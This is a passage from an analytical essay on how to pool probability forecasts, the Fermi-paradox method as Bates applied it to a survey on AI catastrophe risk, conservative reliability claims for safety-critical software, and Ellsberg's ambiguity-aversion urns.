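| After, if they update and then pool | 50% | 8.3% | 23.2% | 29.2% |
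| After, if they pool and then update | – | – | 23.2% | 34.4% |

A pooling rule is externally Bayesian if pooling forecasts and then updating on shared evidence gives the same result as updating first and then pooling. If new evidence multiplies each expert's odds by nine, it also multiplies the geometric mean of those odds by nine, so geometric pooling meets this condition. Genest (1984), in *A Characterization Theorem for Externally Bayesian Groups*, proved that under certain regularity conditions no other formula does. Dietrich and List (2014) point out in *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling* that if the order mattered, someone who controlled a piece of news could change the group's opinion by choosing when to release it.

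One reply is that the order should matter, because the warning is also evidence about the experts. The first expert gave the warning an 18% chance of appearing (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1) and the second gave it 10.8%, so the first made the better prediction. Elkin and Pettigrew make this point with two equally expert racegoers who disagree about whether a horse won yesterday and then learn that it did.

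Howard Raiffa published a theorem in 1968 that shows how to make linear pooling consistent. The group multiplies each expert's weight by the probability she gave to the evidence, then rescales the weights to add up to one. Here the first expert's weight rises from 50% to 62.5%, and 0.625 × 50% + 0.375 × 8.3% = 34.4%, the same as pooling first and then updating. External Bayesianity is therefore an argument for geometric pooling only if the experts should keep the same weights however well they predicted the evidence.

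Linear pooling also has axioms in its favour. Aczél and Wagner in 1980 and McConway in 1981 proved that, with at least three possible outcomes, it is the only rule under which a group whose members all agree keeps their shared opinion and the group's probability for an event depends only on the members' probabilities for that event. A linear pool therefore gives rain a 50% chance in the example above, however finely the forecasters divide it. Dietrich and List add that nobody can change the group's probability of snow by putting hail on the agenda. The axioms alone do not settle the choice, however, because according to *Graphical Representations of Consensus Belief* (2013), Genest also showed that a rule with both properties cannot be externally Bayesian unless it copies one member.

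### How much one low forecast should count

Defenders of geometric pooling like its sensitivity to very low forecasts. Suppose an outsider puts a risk at 10% and a well-informed insider puts it at 0.1%. If stronger evidence led the insider to say 0.01% instead, the linear pool would fall only from 5.05% to 5.005%, while the geometric pool would fall from 1.04% to 0.33%.

The same sensitivity can lead to bad decisions. Suppose a person can choose between a certain prize worth 10 and a gamble that pays 500 with an unknown probability, which one expert puts at 10% and another at 0.1%. The gamble is worth about 25 under the linear pool but only about 5 under the geometric pool. If the second expert said one in a billion, the gamble would still be worth about 25 under the linear pool, but under the geometric pool it would be worth less than the certain prize even if it paid 500,000. That is hard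 to accept if either expert might be right. Scientists have given figures this low, as in the debate over particle colliders.

Members of the forecasting group Samotsvety faced this choice in October 2022, when they estimated the chance that a nuclear weapon would hit London that month. Their seven estimates were 1%, 0.1251%, 0.12%, 0.1%, 0.056%, 0.0144% and 0.000001%.

| Method | Pooled probability |
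|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 0.20% |
| Median | 0.10% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 0.02% |
| Geometric mean of odds, without the highest and lowest figures | 0.07% |

The highest forecast accounts for 71% of the arithmetic mean, and the lowest cuts the geometric mean to about a fifth of what the other six would give. Samotsvety dropped both before taking a geometric mean. This limits the influence of any one member, but it also discards the forecasts that matter most if those two forecasters know something the others do not.

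### Which pool scores best

The main argument for geometric pooling is its record of accuracy. In *Combining Multiple Probability Predictions Using a Simple Logit Model* (2014), Satopää and colleagues pooled the answers of 1,300 forecasters to 69 geopolitical questions and found that the geometric mean of odds was more accurate than the arithmetic mean or the median.

A later test used 847 resolved yes-or-no questions from the forecasting website Metaculus and measured accuracy with two scores, for which lower is better. The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. The log score is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the forecast gave to the actual outcome.

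| Method | Brier, equal weights | Log, equal weights | Brier, recent forecasts weighted more | Log, recent forecasts weighted more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geometric mean of probabilities | 0.128 | 0.409 | 0.114 | 0.368 |
| Geometric mean of odds | 0.130 | 0.409 | 0.116 | 0.370 |
| Median | 0.134 | 0.417 | 0.121 | 0.380 |
| Arithmetic mean | 0.138 | 0.438 | 0.122 | 0.392 |

Both geometric means beat the arithmetic mean, but giving more weight to recent forecasts improved scores more than the choice of method did. The geometric mean of probabilities scored best despite its defects, probably because Metaculus users tended to overestimate how likely events were, and this mean gives lower estimates. In a later rerun, it no longer beat the geometric mean of odds.

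In theory, the best way to pool forecasts depends on the scoring rule, and *From Proper Scoring Rules to Max-Min Optimal Forecast Aggregation* (2021) pairs each rule with a pooling method. Suppose two experts say 10% and 50%, and a forecaster who cannot tell which is better would otherwise copy one at random. Reporting the linear pool of 30% improves her expected Brier score by 0.04 whether or not the event happens, the largest improvement she can guarantee. For the log score, the geometric pool of 25% gives the largest guaranteed improvement, 0.11. On Metaculus, however, geometric pooling did better on both scores.

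Evidence from AI forecasters is more mixed. *ForecastBench* (2024), a benchmark that tests AI models on questions about future events, reports Brier scores of 0.194 for both geometric means and 0.197 for the median, a difference far smaller than the margin of error. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) favors averaging log-odds when one AI system forecasts the same question several times, but only on empirical grounds. If four runs say 95% and a fifth run fails and returns 50%, the failed run lowers the arithmetic mean by nine percentage points but the log-odds average by only four.

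Peng, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Two Heads Are Better Than One*, tested whether pairs of weaker AI models could match the best single model in each of 16 groups. With equal weights, the arithmetic mean did so for 6.2% of 1,121 pairs and the geometric mean of odds for 4.6%. With weights learned from separate training questions, linear pooling succeeded for 28.1% of pairs and log-odds pooling for 7.5%. The linear weights did not have to add up to one, so they could also scale down forecasts that were generally too high, but the researchers found that recalibrating the individual models could not generally explain the gains.

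*Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* (2026) found that the median generally did better than the arithmetic mean for pooling up to 30 human forecasts from a tournament. The arithmetic mean therefore often does worse than the alternatives when all forecasts get equal weight, but no alternative is best in every case.

These tests provide little evidence about very small probabilities. If an event has a 1% chance of happening, a forecast of 0.1% raises the expected Brier score by only (0.01 − 0.001)², or 0.00008. That is about a hundredth of the gap between the arithmetic mean and the geometric mean of odds on Metaculus, but the same error would cut a safety budget proportional to the forecast to a tenth. The log score penalizes the error heavily, but only when the event happens. Nobody can collect enough resolved questions about civilization-ending catastrophes to compare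 pooling methods this way.

### Extremizing and what the experts know

Many forecasters also extremize a pooled forecast, which means raising its odds to a power greater than one to push the probability away from 50%. *Every pooling rule has its world* (Tammet, Järv and Draheim, 2026) shows when this is correct. Suppose two experts start from a 50% probability, see independent evidence and each arrive at 80%. Each expert's evidence favours the event by four to one, so the combined evidence favours it by 16 to one, which gives a probability of 94%. Squaring the odds of the geometric pool gives the same answer. If both experts saw the same evidence, the combined probability is 80% and the pool should not be extremized. If their evidence partly overlaps, the right power is between one and two. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) gives conditions under which the best pool is a weighted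 sum of log-odds whose weights need not add up to one.

An extremized geometric mean had the best Brier score in the data of Satopää and colleagues. On Metaculus, extremizing with a power of 2.5 made the log score worse, while a power of 1.5 gave the best results on recent questions. This does not show that 1.5 will work in future, because choosing the power after seeing the answers almost always improves the score. By Metaculus's own measure, its forecasters were 22% underconfident before 2020 and 4% afterwards, which leaves much less for extremizing to correct.

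For rare catastrophes, extremizing can move the forecast in the wrong direction. Suppose two experts start from a base rate of 1%, see independent evidence and each arrive at 10%. Each expert's evidence multiplies the odds by 11, so together the evidence multiplies them by 121, from 1/99 to 1.22, and the correct probability is 55%. Squaring the odds of the geometric pool gives 1.2%, because it treats 10% as evidence against the event when it is evidence for it. An analyst who wants to extremize therefore needs to know the experts' base rate as well as their final forecasts.

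Sometimes no average of the forecasts can be right. Suppose three players are dealt a jack, a queen and a king, one card each, and the first two look at their own cards and estimate the chance that the third has the king. If both say 50%, neither has the king, so the third player must have it. The correct probability is 100%, but any average of the two forecasts is 50%. Experts' forecasts of a catastrophe may likewise not be enough to determine the answer, although their evidence rarely fits together so neatly.

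### From a pooled forecast to a decision

The critic who proposed the two-coin bet, with its 1% or 49% chance of winning, has the planner use both kinds of mean at different stages. She first uses geometric means to combine other people's estimates of each quantity. She then forms her own distribution for each quantity and works out the resulting distribution over the risk. Finally, she takes the arithmetic mean of that distribution and acts on that mean.

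Suppose three forecasters put the odds of a catastrophe at 1:1000, 1:100 and 1:10. The geometric mean is 1:100, or a probability of about 1%. The standard deviation of the log-odds corresponds to a factor of about 6.5 in either direction. The planner still has to decide how uncertain this spread should make her. The table compares four answers. Its second and third rows use a bell curve over the log-odds, and the last column gives the value of removing a tenth of the risk if the catastrophe would cost $1 trillion.

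| What the planner believes | Mean risk | Value of the programme |
|---|---|---|
| The odds are exactly 1:100 | 1.0% | $1.0 billion |
| The forecasts are independent, noisy readings of one number, leaving a standard deviation of a factor of 3 | 1.7% | $1.7 billion |
| The truth could differ from 1:100 as widely as the forecasts do, by a factor of 6.5 | 3.9% | $3.9 billion |
| One of the three forecasts is right, and each is equally likely to be | 3.4% | $3.4 billion |

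The critic illustrated the last step with a bet that pays $98.80 if the event happens and costs $1.20 if it does not. A player needs a 1.2% chance to break even, so she would refuse the bet if she used the pooled figure of 1% and accept it if she averaged over her distribution. The critic put that average at about 1.4%, apparently by using the standard deviation of base-10 logarithms in a formula for natural ones. The correct figure for a factor of 6.5 is 3.9%. This is higher than the 3.4% from averaging the three forecasts directly, so pooling geometrically at the start does not always lead to a smaller budget.

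The difference grows when a catastrophe requires several steps, as in Bates's model of AI risk. If it requires two independent steps and the planner has the third row's distribution for each, multiplying the pooled figures gives about 0.01%, while multiplying the means gives 0.15%.

For a risk that recurs every period, the planner should again work out the result under each estimate and then average the results, because neither mean of the estimates gives the right figure. Suppose two experts put an institution's annual chance of failure at 10% and 0.1%. Its expected lifetime is 10 years under the first estimate and 1,000 years under the second, so if she gives them equal credence, she should expect 505 years. The arithmetic mean of the two rates would give about 20 years, and the geometric mean of the odds about 96.

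### One number or several models

How to pool experts' forecasts depends on why the experts disagree. Tammet and colleagues give the example of a question about "Cambridge" that has a 30% chance of a yes answer if the name refers to the English city and an 80% chance if it refers to the one in Massachusetts. If the two readings are equally likely, the probability of yes is 55%, by the law of total probability. The same reasoning applies to experts who each assume a different theory. At most one of the theories is right, and the geometric mean of the experts' figures is not the probability of any event.

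Dietrich and List argue that linear pooling can be fair to the members of a group but is not a sound way to combine their evidence. They recommend geometric pooling when experts interpret the same evidence differently, and multiplying probabilities when each expert holds private evidence. Their argument is convincing in both cases, but it does not apply to rival theories like the two readings of "Cambridge", where an arithmetic mean weighted by the planner's credences is exactly right.

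A real analysis resembles the previous section's example of five models of war. One analyst fitted many statistical distributions to the record of war deaths and used each to estimate the annual chance of a war that causes human extinction. Among the 100 that fitted best, the median estimate was about six in 100 trillion and the arithmetic mean was 0.13%. These distributions are rival models, so the planner should use an arithmetic mean, but she need not weight them equally. The analyst calculates that even an annual risk of about 0.012% implies that a war which killed a tenth of humanity in a year would have roughly a 15% chance of killing everyone. If she finds that implausible, she should give less weight to the models that imply it.

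Many panels contain both kinds of disagreement. Suppose three experts accept a theory on which a catastrophe is unlikely and put the risk at 0.1%, 0.2% and 0.4%, while three others accept a rival theory and put it at 10%, 20% and 40%. Pooling all six estimates geometrically gives 2.3%. Pooling geometrically within each camp gives 0.2% and 20.9%, and a planner who thinks the two theories equally likely should then average these to get 10.6%. She can do this only if she knows which theory each expert assumed. A survey that asks only for an overall probability doesn't record this, and the experts may already have allowed for the chance that their own theory is wrong. Surveys would be more useful if they asked each expert for the risk under each theory and, separately, how likely each theory is to be true.

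## The share of possible worlds in which the risk is low

The planner has 60% credence that her risk is 0.1%, and 90% credence that it is no more than 2%. She might conclude that she probably lives in a fairly safe world and needs to spend little, even though her mean risk is 4.66%. The most developed argument for reasoning this way about AI borrows a method from the search for extraterrestrial life, where a large mean really can mislead.

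### Why the galaxy may be empty

In 1950 the physicist Enrico Fermi asked his colleagues about extraterrestrials, "Where are they?" The Milky Way has about 300 billion stars, so even if each had only a small chance of hosting a civilization, there should have been many. Nobody has found any. Astronomers usually estimate the number of detectable civilizations with the Drake equation, which multiplies seven factors, including the fraction of habitable planets where life begins and the number of years a detectable civilization lasts. Published estimates range from 0.0003 to 100 million civilizations in the galaxy.

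Sandberg, Drexler and Ord (2018), in *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox*, argued that the puzzle of why we see no other civilizations comes from using a single best guess for each factor in the estimate of how many there are. In their toy example, the chance of a civilization at each star is the product of nine factors, and each factor is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 0.2. An astronomer who uses the midpoint, 0.1, for every factor gets a chance of one in a billion per star. Among 100 billion stars she should expect 100 civilizations, and the probability of none is 3.7 × 10⁻⁴⁴. But if she draws each factor at random from its range and repeats the calculation many times, the galaxy is empty in 21% of her trials.

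The mean number of civilizations is 100 in both calculations. In the second, a few trials in which most factors are high produce thousands of civilizations, while the median trial has an expected number of only about nine. The mean can therefore be large even when there is a good chance that the galaxy is empty.

Sandberg and colleagues then did the same for the real equation in two ways. They recombined published estimates by picking one at random for each factor, and separately used their own judgment of how uncertain the science is.

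| Source of the uncertainty | Mean number of civilizations | Median | Chance we are alone in the galaxy | Chance we are alone in the observable universe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published estimates, recombined | 53 million | 100 | 30% | 10% |
| Their own judgment of the science | 27 million | 0.32 | 52% | 38% |

Most of the spread in the own version of the estimate in "Dissolving the Fermi Paradox" comes from the origin of life. Nobody knows how often life starts on a suitable planet, and the paper uses a distribution for the rate with a standard deviation of 50 orders of magnitude. Even with the most optimistic published value for every other factor, it gives 41% credence that we are alone in the galaxy.

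Sandberg and colleagues' estimate of the chance that we are alone in the galaxy is an arithmetic mean of probabilities, not a geometric mean. If a given set of factors leads us to expect N civilizations, the chance of finding none is about exp(−N). The overall chance of an empty galaxy is the mean of exp(−N) over every set of factors, weighted by credence. Sandberg and colleagues reported the share of cases with N below one instead, because it is simpler and differs from this mean by only about 1%.

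### Bates's survey and simulation

Alex Bates, a health economist who posts online as Froolow, applied the method to AI in his 2022 essay. He wrote it for a contest run by the Future Fund, a grant-maker that put the risk of catastrophe from advanced AI at about 15% and had said that a figure of 3% would greatly change its plans.

Bates found only one model of AI risk with explicit probabilities, published by the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith in 2021, and ten reviews that gave their own numbers for it. Carlsmith's model has six steps, all of which must occur for a catastrophe to follow. Bates dropped the step in which people develop advanced AI, because the contest took that for granted, and added one to exclude deliberate misuse. He then asked his 42 respondents for the probability of each step, assuming the earlier ones had occurred. One step concerns alignment, which means making an AI system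 pursue what its designers intend.

| Step | Average of all answers | Average of experts' answers |
|---|---|---|
| People have strong incentives to build and use advanced AI | 97.2% | 95.1% |
| Aligned systems are much harder to build than attractive misaligned ones | 72.8% | 75.6% |
| Nobody deliberately gives the AI a catastrophic task | 62.5% | 69.3% |
| The AI gets inputs that give it the power to do great damage | 85.1% | 85.9% |
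| It permanently disempowers roughly all of humanity | 57.0% | 75.9% |
| This is an existential catastrophe | 87.2% | 91.1% |
| Product of the six averages | 18.7% | 29.6% |
| Direct estimate of the whole risk | 23.2% | 39.1% |

To allow for uncertainty, Bates built 5,000 synthetic forecasts. For each one, he picked a random respondent's answer to each of the six questions and multiplied the answers. The geometric mean of odds across these forecasts was 1.6%, less than a tenth of 18.7%. About 51% of the forecasts were below 3%, and about 5% were at 50% or more. When he used only the experts' answers, between 35% and 40% were below 3%. Bates concluded that we more likely than not live in a world where the risk is below 3%.

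In an early version of the essay, Bates called 1.6% the "geometric mean". After readers asked which kind he meant, he changed this to "geometric mean of odds", which is what he had calculated. He also narrowed his conclusion from AI catastrophe in general to catastrophe from an out-of-control AI. In the early version's summary, he wrote that the best way to tell safe worlds from dangerous ones was to study whether alignment will be easy. In a later version's summary, he recommended studying whether humanity could stop an AI that had already gained substantial resources.

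### Where the fall from 18.7% to 1.6% came from

Bates attributed the fall to the fact that low and high answers do not cancel out when we multiply them. If four steps each have a probability of 60% and a fifth has 10%, the product is about 1%, and even a probability of 100% for a sixth and final step cannot raise it. This explains well why so many synthetic forecasts are low, but it does not show that uncertainty lowers the mean.

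Suppose a catastrophe requires two steps, and each has a probability of either 10% or 90%, with equal credence. If the two are independent, the four possible risks are 1%, 9%, 9% and 81%. Three of the four are below 10%, but the 81% risk raises the overall mean to 25%, which is the product of the two average probabilities of 50%. In general, if X and Y are independent, E[XY] = E[X]E[Y], so a wider spread in either one does not lower the mean of the product if its own mean stays the same.

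Bates's own data confirm this. The critic who proposed the two-coin bet pointed out that the arithmetic mean of the 5,000 synthetic forecasts was 9.65%. At another reader's request, Bates took the arithmetic mean of the answers to each question and multiplied the six means, which gave 9.74%. He thought some missing answers explained the small difference.

| Type of average | Average each step, then multiply | Multiply, then average the 5,000 results |
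|---|---|---|
| Geometric mean of odds | 18.7% | 1.6% |
| Arithmetic mean | 9.74% | 9.65% |

The 18.7% was high because Bates had also used the geometric mean of odds to average the answers to each question. That mean gives great weight to answers near 0% or 100%. For answers of 50%, 90% and 99%, the arithmetic mean is 80% but the geometric mean of odds is 91%. Most answers to the six questions were above 50%, so this method raised the starting figure, but it lowered the final one because the products of those answers were mostly small. With arithmetic means at both stages, the simulation made almost no difference to the estimate.

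Bates's distribution also implies that the overall probability of catastrophe is higher than 1.6%. It puts 7.6% credence on risks above 35%, and as one commenter noted, those worlds alone contribute at least 0.076 × 0.35, or 2.66%. If about 5 percentage points of that credence are on risks of at least 50%, their minimum contribution rises to 3.4%, which is above the Future Fund's threshold.

### A count is not a probability

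Bates quoted a thought experiment from the writer Scott Alexander to explain why the mean can mislead. God flips a coin and creates ten billion alien civilizations if it lands heads and none if it lands tails. The mean is five billion, but nobody should be surprised to see none.

A commenter replied with an example in which God flips a coin to decide whether the risk of extinction is 3% or 33%. Our probability of extinction is then 18%, so the mean is the figure we want. In Alexander's example, the mean is a number of civilizations, but the question is whether there are any. The probability that there are any is 50%, which is the mean of a 100% chance and a 0% chance.

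The expected number of civilizations in a galaxy can be enormous even if the chance of there being any is modest, because a galaxy can contain millions of them. Extinction can happen at most once, so its expected number is the same as its probability, and there is no large mean to explain away. Sandberg and colleagues averaged the probability of the event over all the possible worlds, and doing the same for AI gives a risk of about 9.65%.

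### Mixing different people's answers

The synthetic forecasts combine one person's answer about alignment with another's answer about whether humanity could stop a dangerous AI. This is harmless if people's answers to different questions are unrelated, but someone who is optimistic about one step may well be optimistic about the rest.

A commenter described two respondents, one who gives each of the six steps a probability of 10% and one who gives each 99%. Their answers imply overall risks of one in a million and 94%. The table compares the result of giving the two respondents equal credence with the result of picking each of the six answers at random from one or the other.

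| | Each person's answers kept together | Answers mixed at random |
|---|---|---|
| Mean risk | 47% | 2.6% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 0.4% | 0.1% |
| Share of worlds with a risk below 3% | 50% | 89% |

Mixing the two respondents' answers reduces the mean risk to about an eighteenth of its unmixed value and creates many "safe" worlds that neither respondent believes in. Only one of the 64 possible combinations takes all six answers from the more worried respondent.

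Bates warned in the essay that the method was "incredibly brittle" when the steps are correlated. If researchers built AI by simulating a human brain, for example, that might also make alignment easier. In reply to the commenter, he called correlation the strongest argument against his analysis, but said that the correlations in his survey were modest and mostly involved the alignment question. Judging by his figures, they appear to matter a good deal. When he multiplied each respondent's own six answers, the arithmetic mean of the results was 17.3%, compared with about 9.6% for the mixed forecasts. The geometric means of odds were 2.3% and 1.6%, respectively.

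Mixing the answers could be right if the correlations came from a bias, such as a general gloominess that distorts every answer. But the correlations might reflect a real connection between the steps, in which case mixing discards some of what the respondents know. The survey cannot show which explanation is correct. Without evidence of a bias, 17.3% summarizes the respondents' beliefs better than 9.65%, and it is close to the Future Fund's 15%.

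The share of safe worlds also depends on a few very low answers. When Bates dropped the highest and lowest tenth of the answers to each question, the geometric mean of odds rose from 1.6% to about 7%, and far fewer of the synthetic forecasts were extremely low. He said he didn't know whether excluding those answers was reasonable, since some might reflect real uncertainty.

A more basic difficulty is that the synthetic worlds are combinations of best guesses. One respondent might be confident that the risk is 50%. Another might think alignment is equally likely to be easy, with a 1% risk, or very hard, with a 99% risk. Both would report a risk of 50%. If all 42 respondents were like the second, half of their credence would be on very safe worlds, but the simulation would show none, because its only input from each respondent is the 50%. It measures how much respondents disagree with each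 other, but not how uncertain each of them is. To measure how much credence they give to safe worlds, a survey would have to ask for a range or a set of scenarios. Some of Bates's respondents told him that one number could not express their view.

### Chains of steps

Long chains of steps tend to produce low probabilities whatever the subject. One reader showed this by replacing the survey answers with random numbers between 10% and 90%. Since the average for each of the six steps is 50%, the mean of the products is 0.5⁶, or 1.6%. About 85% of the products are below 3%, a larger share of "safe" worlds than in Bates's survey, although the inputs contain no information about AI.

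The effect reverses if we apply the same ignorance to the conditions for avoiding catastrophe. Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, has argued that catastrophe is the default and that several things must all go right to avoid it. If there were six such things, each with a random probability between 10% and 90%, the mean risk would be 98.4%, and about 85% of the possible worlds would have a risk above 97%. One commenter expected such a model to give a much higher figure, but thought that figure would be just as unreliable as the low one.

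People who answer questions about a long chain may also fail to assume that the earlier steps have happened. When answering the fifth question, they should assume that people have built a misaligned AI and given it a great deal of power, which should probably raise their estimate of the remaining danger. A respondent who forgets this, or who avoids extreme answers out of caution, will give too low a figure, and multiplying six such figures compounds the error.

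Some of the steps may not be necessary either. One critic argued that people would eventually build advanced AI out of curiosity even without strong incentives, and that somebody would try something careless even if alignment were easy. When Bates merged some of the steps, leaving four, the share of very safe worlds fell but the geometric mean of odds hardly changed. He also replied that critics who prefer another structure should publish a model with numbers. That is a fair request, but the lack of rival models is not evidence that the published one is right.

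### The house with faulty wiring

Bates answered many of his critics by saying that the average was never his main point. He asked one of them to imagine buying a house after a warning that some houses in the area have faulty wiring, which puts the chance of a fire at about 10% a year. A builder then explains that houses wired by an electrician named Smith, who did bad work, have a 50% chance of fire each year, and the others about 1%. The buyer should find out who wired the house instead of acting as if the risk were 10%. If it was Smith, the buyer should replace the wiring or sell, and if it was someone else, the buyer can save money on insurance.

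The example supports looking at the whole distribution, but it also shows why the share of safe worlds is a poor guide to spending. For the average risk to be 10%, the owner must have 18% credence that Smith wired her house. Suppose the house is worth $300,000 and rewiring costs $20,000. If Smith did wire it, rewiring would lower the annual risk from 50% to 1%, which is worth $147,000 in the first year. Given her 18% credence, the expected benefit is $27,000, so she should pay for the rewiring if she has to decide now. If she decided against it because her house was probably safe, she would save $20,000 but accept a larger expected loss.

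If she can find out who did the wiring, she will pay the $20,000 only if it was Smith. Her expected gain rises from $7,000 to about $23,300, so finding out is worth up to $16,300 to her. Bates made the same argument about AI. If we knew the world was dangerous, we might give up much of AI's economic benefit to stay safe, and if we knew it was safe, we might treat AI much as we now treat natural pandemics. He thought learning which world we live in could save trillions of dollars in unnecessary precautions.

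This is a strong argument for research, if the research can distinguish low-risk worlds from high-risk ones in time. Bates suggested studying whether humanity could contain an AI that was trying to take control, because answers to that question differed most between his low-risk and high-risk forecasts. But a synthetic forecast can be low because it happened to include an optimist's answer. The answer's large effect on the total does not show that an experiment could reveal whether the optimist is right. Nobody has described a test for AI as simple as the homeowner asking to see the electrician's invoice.

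Bates also denied that his result justified cutting spending on AI safety. He said most measures that were cost-effective before his essay would remain so, because people had hardly begun to use the cheap and effective ones. He compared a 1.6% risk to donating bone marrow to a stranger, saying he would think very hard before agreeing if a doctor warned him that it carried that chance of death.

He is right about cheap measures, but the choice of summary matters for more expensive ones. Suppose a programme removes a tenth of the risk of a catastrophe that would cost $1 trillion. The programme is worth $1.6 billion if the risk is 1.6%, $9.65 billion if it is 9.65% and $17.3 billion if it is 17.3%. A funder should pay $1 billion for it at any of these risks, but $5 billion only at the two higher ones.

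### When a different model lowers the mean

In a later essay, Bates argued that researchers had paid too much attention to the numbers in models of AI risk and too little to the structure. In his view, Carlsmith's model covers whether a dangerous AI would clear every hurdle on the way to catastrophe, but it should also account for what might happen first. Researchers could solve alignment in time to prevent the catastrophe, or an asteroid or a nuclear war could destroy humanity before AI does.

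He therefore simulated which would come first, catastrophe from an out-of-control AI, a solution to alignment, or another disaster. He took the possible dates from his 2022 survey but fixed the probability of each step at its mean, so that only the new structure could change the result. The risk from an out-of-control AI fell from 9.8% to 6.7%. The respondents' median date for a solution to alignment was 2060, a few years after their median date for catastrophe, so in a model that used only medians the solution would have come too late. But the simulation also included the views of the roughly one-fifth of respondents who put the solution first.

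This fall is more meaningful than the one from 18.7% to 1.6% because the figures before and after are the same kind of average. The starting figure of 9.8% is also close to the arithmetic mean that the critics calculated for the first essay. The new model includes a way of avoiding catastrophe that the old one left out, which can lower the mean rather than just spread the same risk across more worlds.

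The size of the fall is less certain. Bates assumed that a solution to alignment would arrive all at once and reduce the risk to zero, and he acknowledged that he was not an expert on alignment. Part of the risk also moved to other disasters that came first. In the same model, delaying the invention of advanced AI from 2024 to 2070 roughly halved the risk, because it gave researchers more time. Bates presented the exercise as a demonstration that a model's structure matters. He expected that an expert could find a larger effect, which could presumably go in either direction.

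### Software that might be perfect

The share of safe worlds does place limits on the mean. Let F be the credence that the risk is no higher than some threshold t. The mean is lowest if the risk is zero in all the safe worlds and only just above t in the others. It is highest if the risk is t in the safe worlds and 100% in the others. So

(1 − F)t ≤ E[p] ≤ Ft + (1 − F).

If the risk is below 3% in 51% of possible worlds, as in Bates's simulation, the mean risk could be anywhere from 1.5% to 50.5%. A funder who knew only that share would have almost no idea how much to spend.

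Engineers who assess safety-critical software use the same kind of fraction more successfully, because they combine it with an assumption about the remaining cases. In *Towards a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-based Systems*, Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues point out that assessors can rarely be certain that a reliability claim is true, and that much of the doubt comes from lack of knowledge. In *Confidence*, Bloomfield, Littlewood and Wright (2007) argued that assessing risk properly requires quantifying both the claim and the confidence behind it.

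Suppose an assessor is 99% confident that a reactor's shutdown system fails no more than once in every 1,000 demands. If the claim is wrong, the system might fail every time. Her probability of failure on the next demand could be as high as 0.99 × 0.001 + 0.01 × 1, or 1.1%, eleven times the claimed rate. Even if the system failed only 10% of the time when the claim was wrong, her probability of failure could be 0.2%, twice the claimed rate. If she claimed no more than one failure in a million demands with the same 99% confidence, the upper limit would still be about 1%.

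The share of safe worlds is especially useful when "safe" means that failure is impossible. In *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, Littlewood and Rushby (2012) studied systems with two channels, either of which can keep the system safe. Channel A is ordinary software that presumably contains faults, so an assessor can claim only that it fails rarely. Channel B is so simple and so thoroughly analysed that it may be perfect, meaning that it will never fail however long it runs.

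It would be a mistake to multiply the failure rates of two ordinary channels. Some demands are harder than others, so if A fails on a demand, B becomes more likely to fail on it too. Littlewood and Rushby avoided the problem by using the probability that B is not perfect. If B is perfect, the system cannot fail. If B is imperfect, the assessor can assume the worst, which is that B fails every time A does. The probability that the system fails is therefore at most

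P(A fails on a demand) × P(B is not perfect).

If A fails once in 1,000 demands and B has a 1% chance of being imperfect, the system fails at most once in 100,000 demands. The assessor doesn't need to estimate how often an imperfect B would fail, or how often A and B would fail together. The assessor uses the 99% chance that B is perfect to calculate the overall probability of failure, not as a substitute for it.

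Littlewood and Povyakalo's *Conservative reasoning about epistemic uncertainty for the probability of failure on demand* states that this result holds at the aleatory level, where the two probabilities are treated as known. An assessor who is unsure of both has to average their product, and her doubts about them may be correlated. Suppose the same company built both channels, and she thinks it equally likely to be careful or careless. If it is careful, A fails once in 10,000 demands and B has a 0.1% chance of being imperfect. If it is careless, the figures are one in 100 and 10%. Multiplying the two averages gives a limit of about one failure in 3,900 demands, but averaging the two products gives one in 2,000. Multiplying the averages would be the same mistake as mixing the answers of optimists and pessimists in a simulation.

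The chance of perfection matters most for a system that has to run for a long time. Suppose software has a 90% chance of being perfect and otherwise fails once in 1,000 demands. Its mean failure rate is one in 10,000. Software known to fail at that rate would have a 0.0045% chance of surviving 100,000 demands, but this software has at least a 90% chance, because perfect software never fails. A 90% chance that the failure rate is merely below one in 1,000 gives no such guarantee, since software that fails at nearly that rate is almost certain to fail within 100,000 demands. The threshold need not be zero, but for a long-running system it has to be low enough that a failure remains unlikely over the system's whole working life. Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues extended the two-channel analysis to a channel that is only "quasi-perfect" in *Modeling the probability of failure on demand*.

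## Ambiguity aversion and worst-case rules

The mean, the median and the share of safe worlds all depend on the planner's credences of 60%, 30% and 10%, and she may have little evidence for those numbers. She might therefore want to give bad possibilities more weight than the mean gives them, or plan for the worst world. Economists have studied this kind of caution since 1961. An ambiguity-averse person prefers an option with a known probability to one whose probability is uncertain but has the same mean. A planner who acts only on her mean risk cannot have this preference, because both options have the same mean.

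### Ellsberg's urns

The idea of ambiguity aversion comes from Ellsberg (1961), in *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms*. He imagined an urn with 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in unknown proportions. A player bets on the color of one ball drawn from the urn, choosing first between bets A and B, then between bets C and D.

| Bet | Red (30 balls) | Black (0 to 60 balls) | Yellow (the rest of the 60) | Chance of winning |
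|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $100 | $0 | $0 | 1/3 |
| B | $0 | $100 | $0 | 0 to 2/3 |
| C | $100 | $0 | $100 | 1/3 to 1 |
| D | $0 | $100 | $100 | 2/3 |

Most people choose A over B and D over C, because they know the chance of winning with A and D. No probabilities can explain both choices, because preferring A to B implies thinking red more likely than black, and preferring D to C implies the reverse.

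The two choices violate Savage's sure-thing principle. A and B pay the same as each other on yellow, as do C and D, so yellow should not affect either choice. Without yellow, A is identical to C and B is identical to D, so a person who prefers A to B should also prefer C to D.

Ellsberg's other example has two urns with 100 balls each. One holds 50 red and 50 black balls, and the other holds red and black balls in an unknown mix. Most people don't care which colour they bet on, but they would rather bet on the urn with the known mix. Their choices imply that they give red and black each a probability below one half in the unknown urn.

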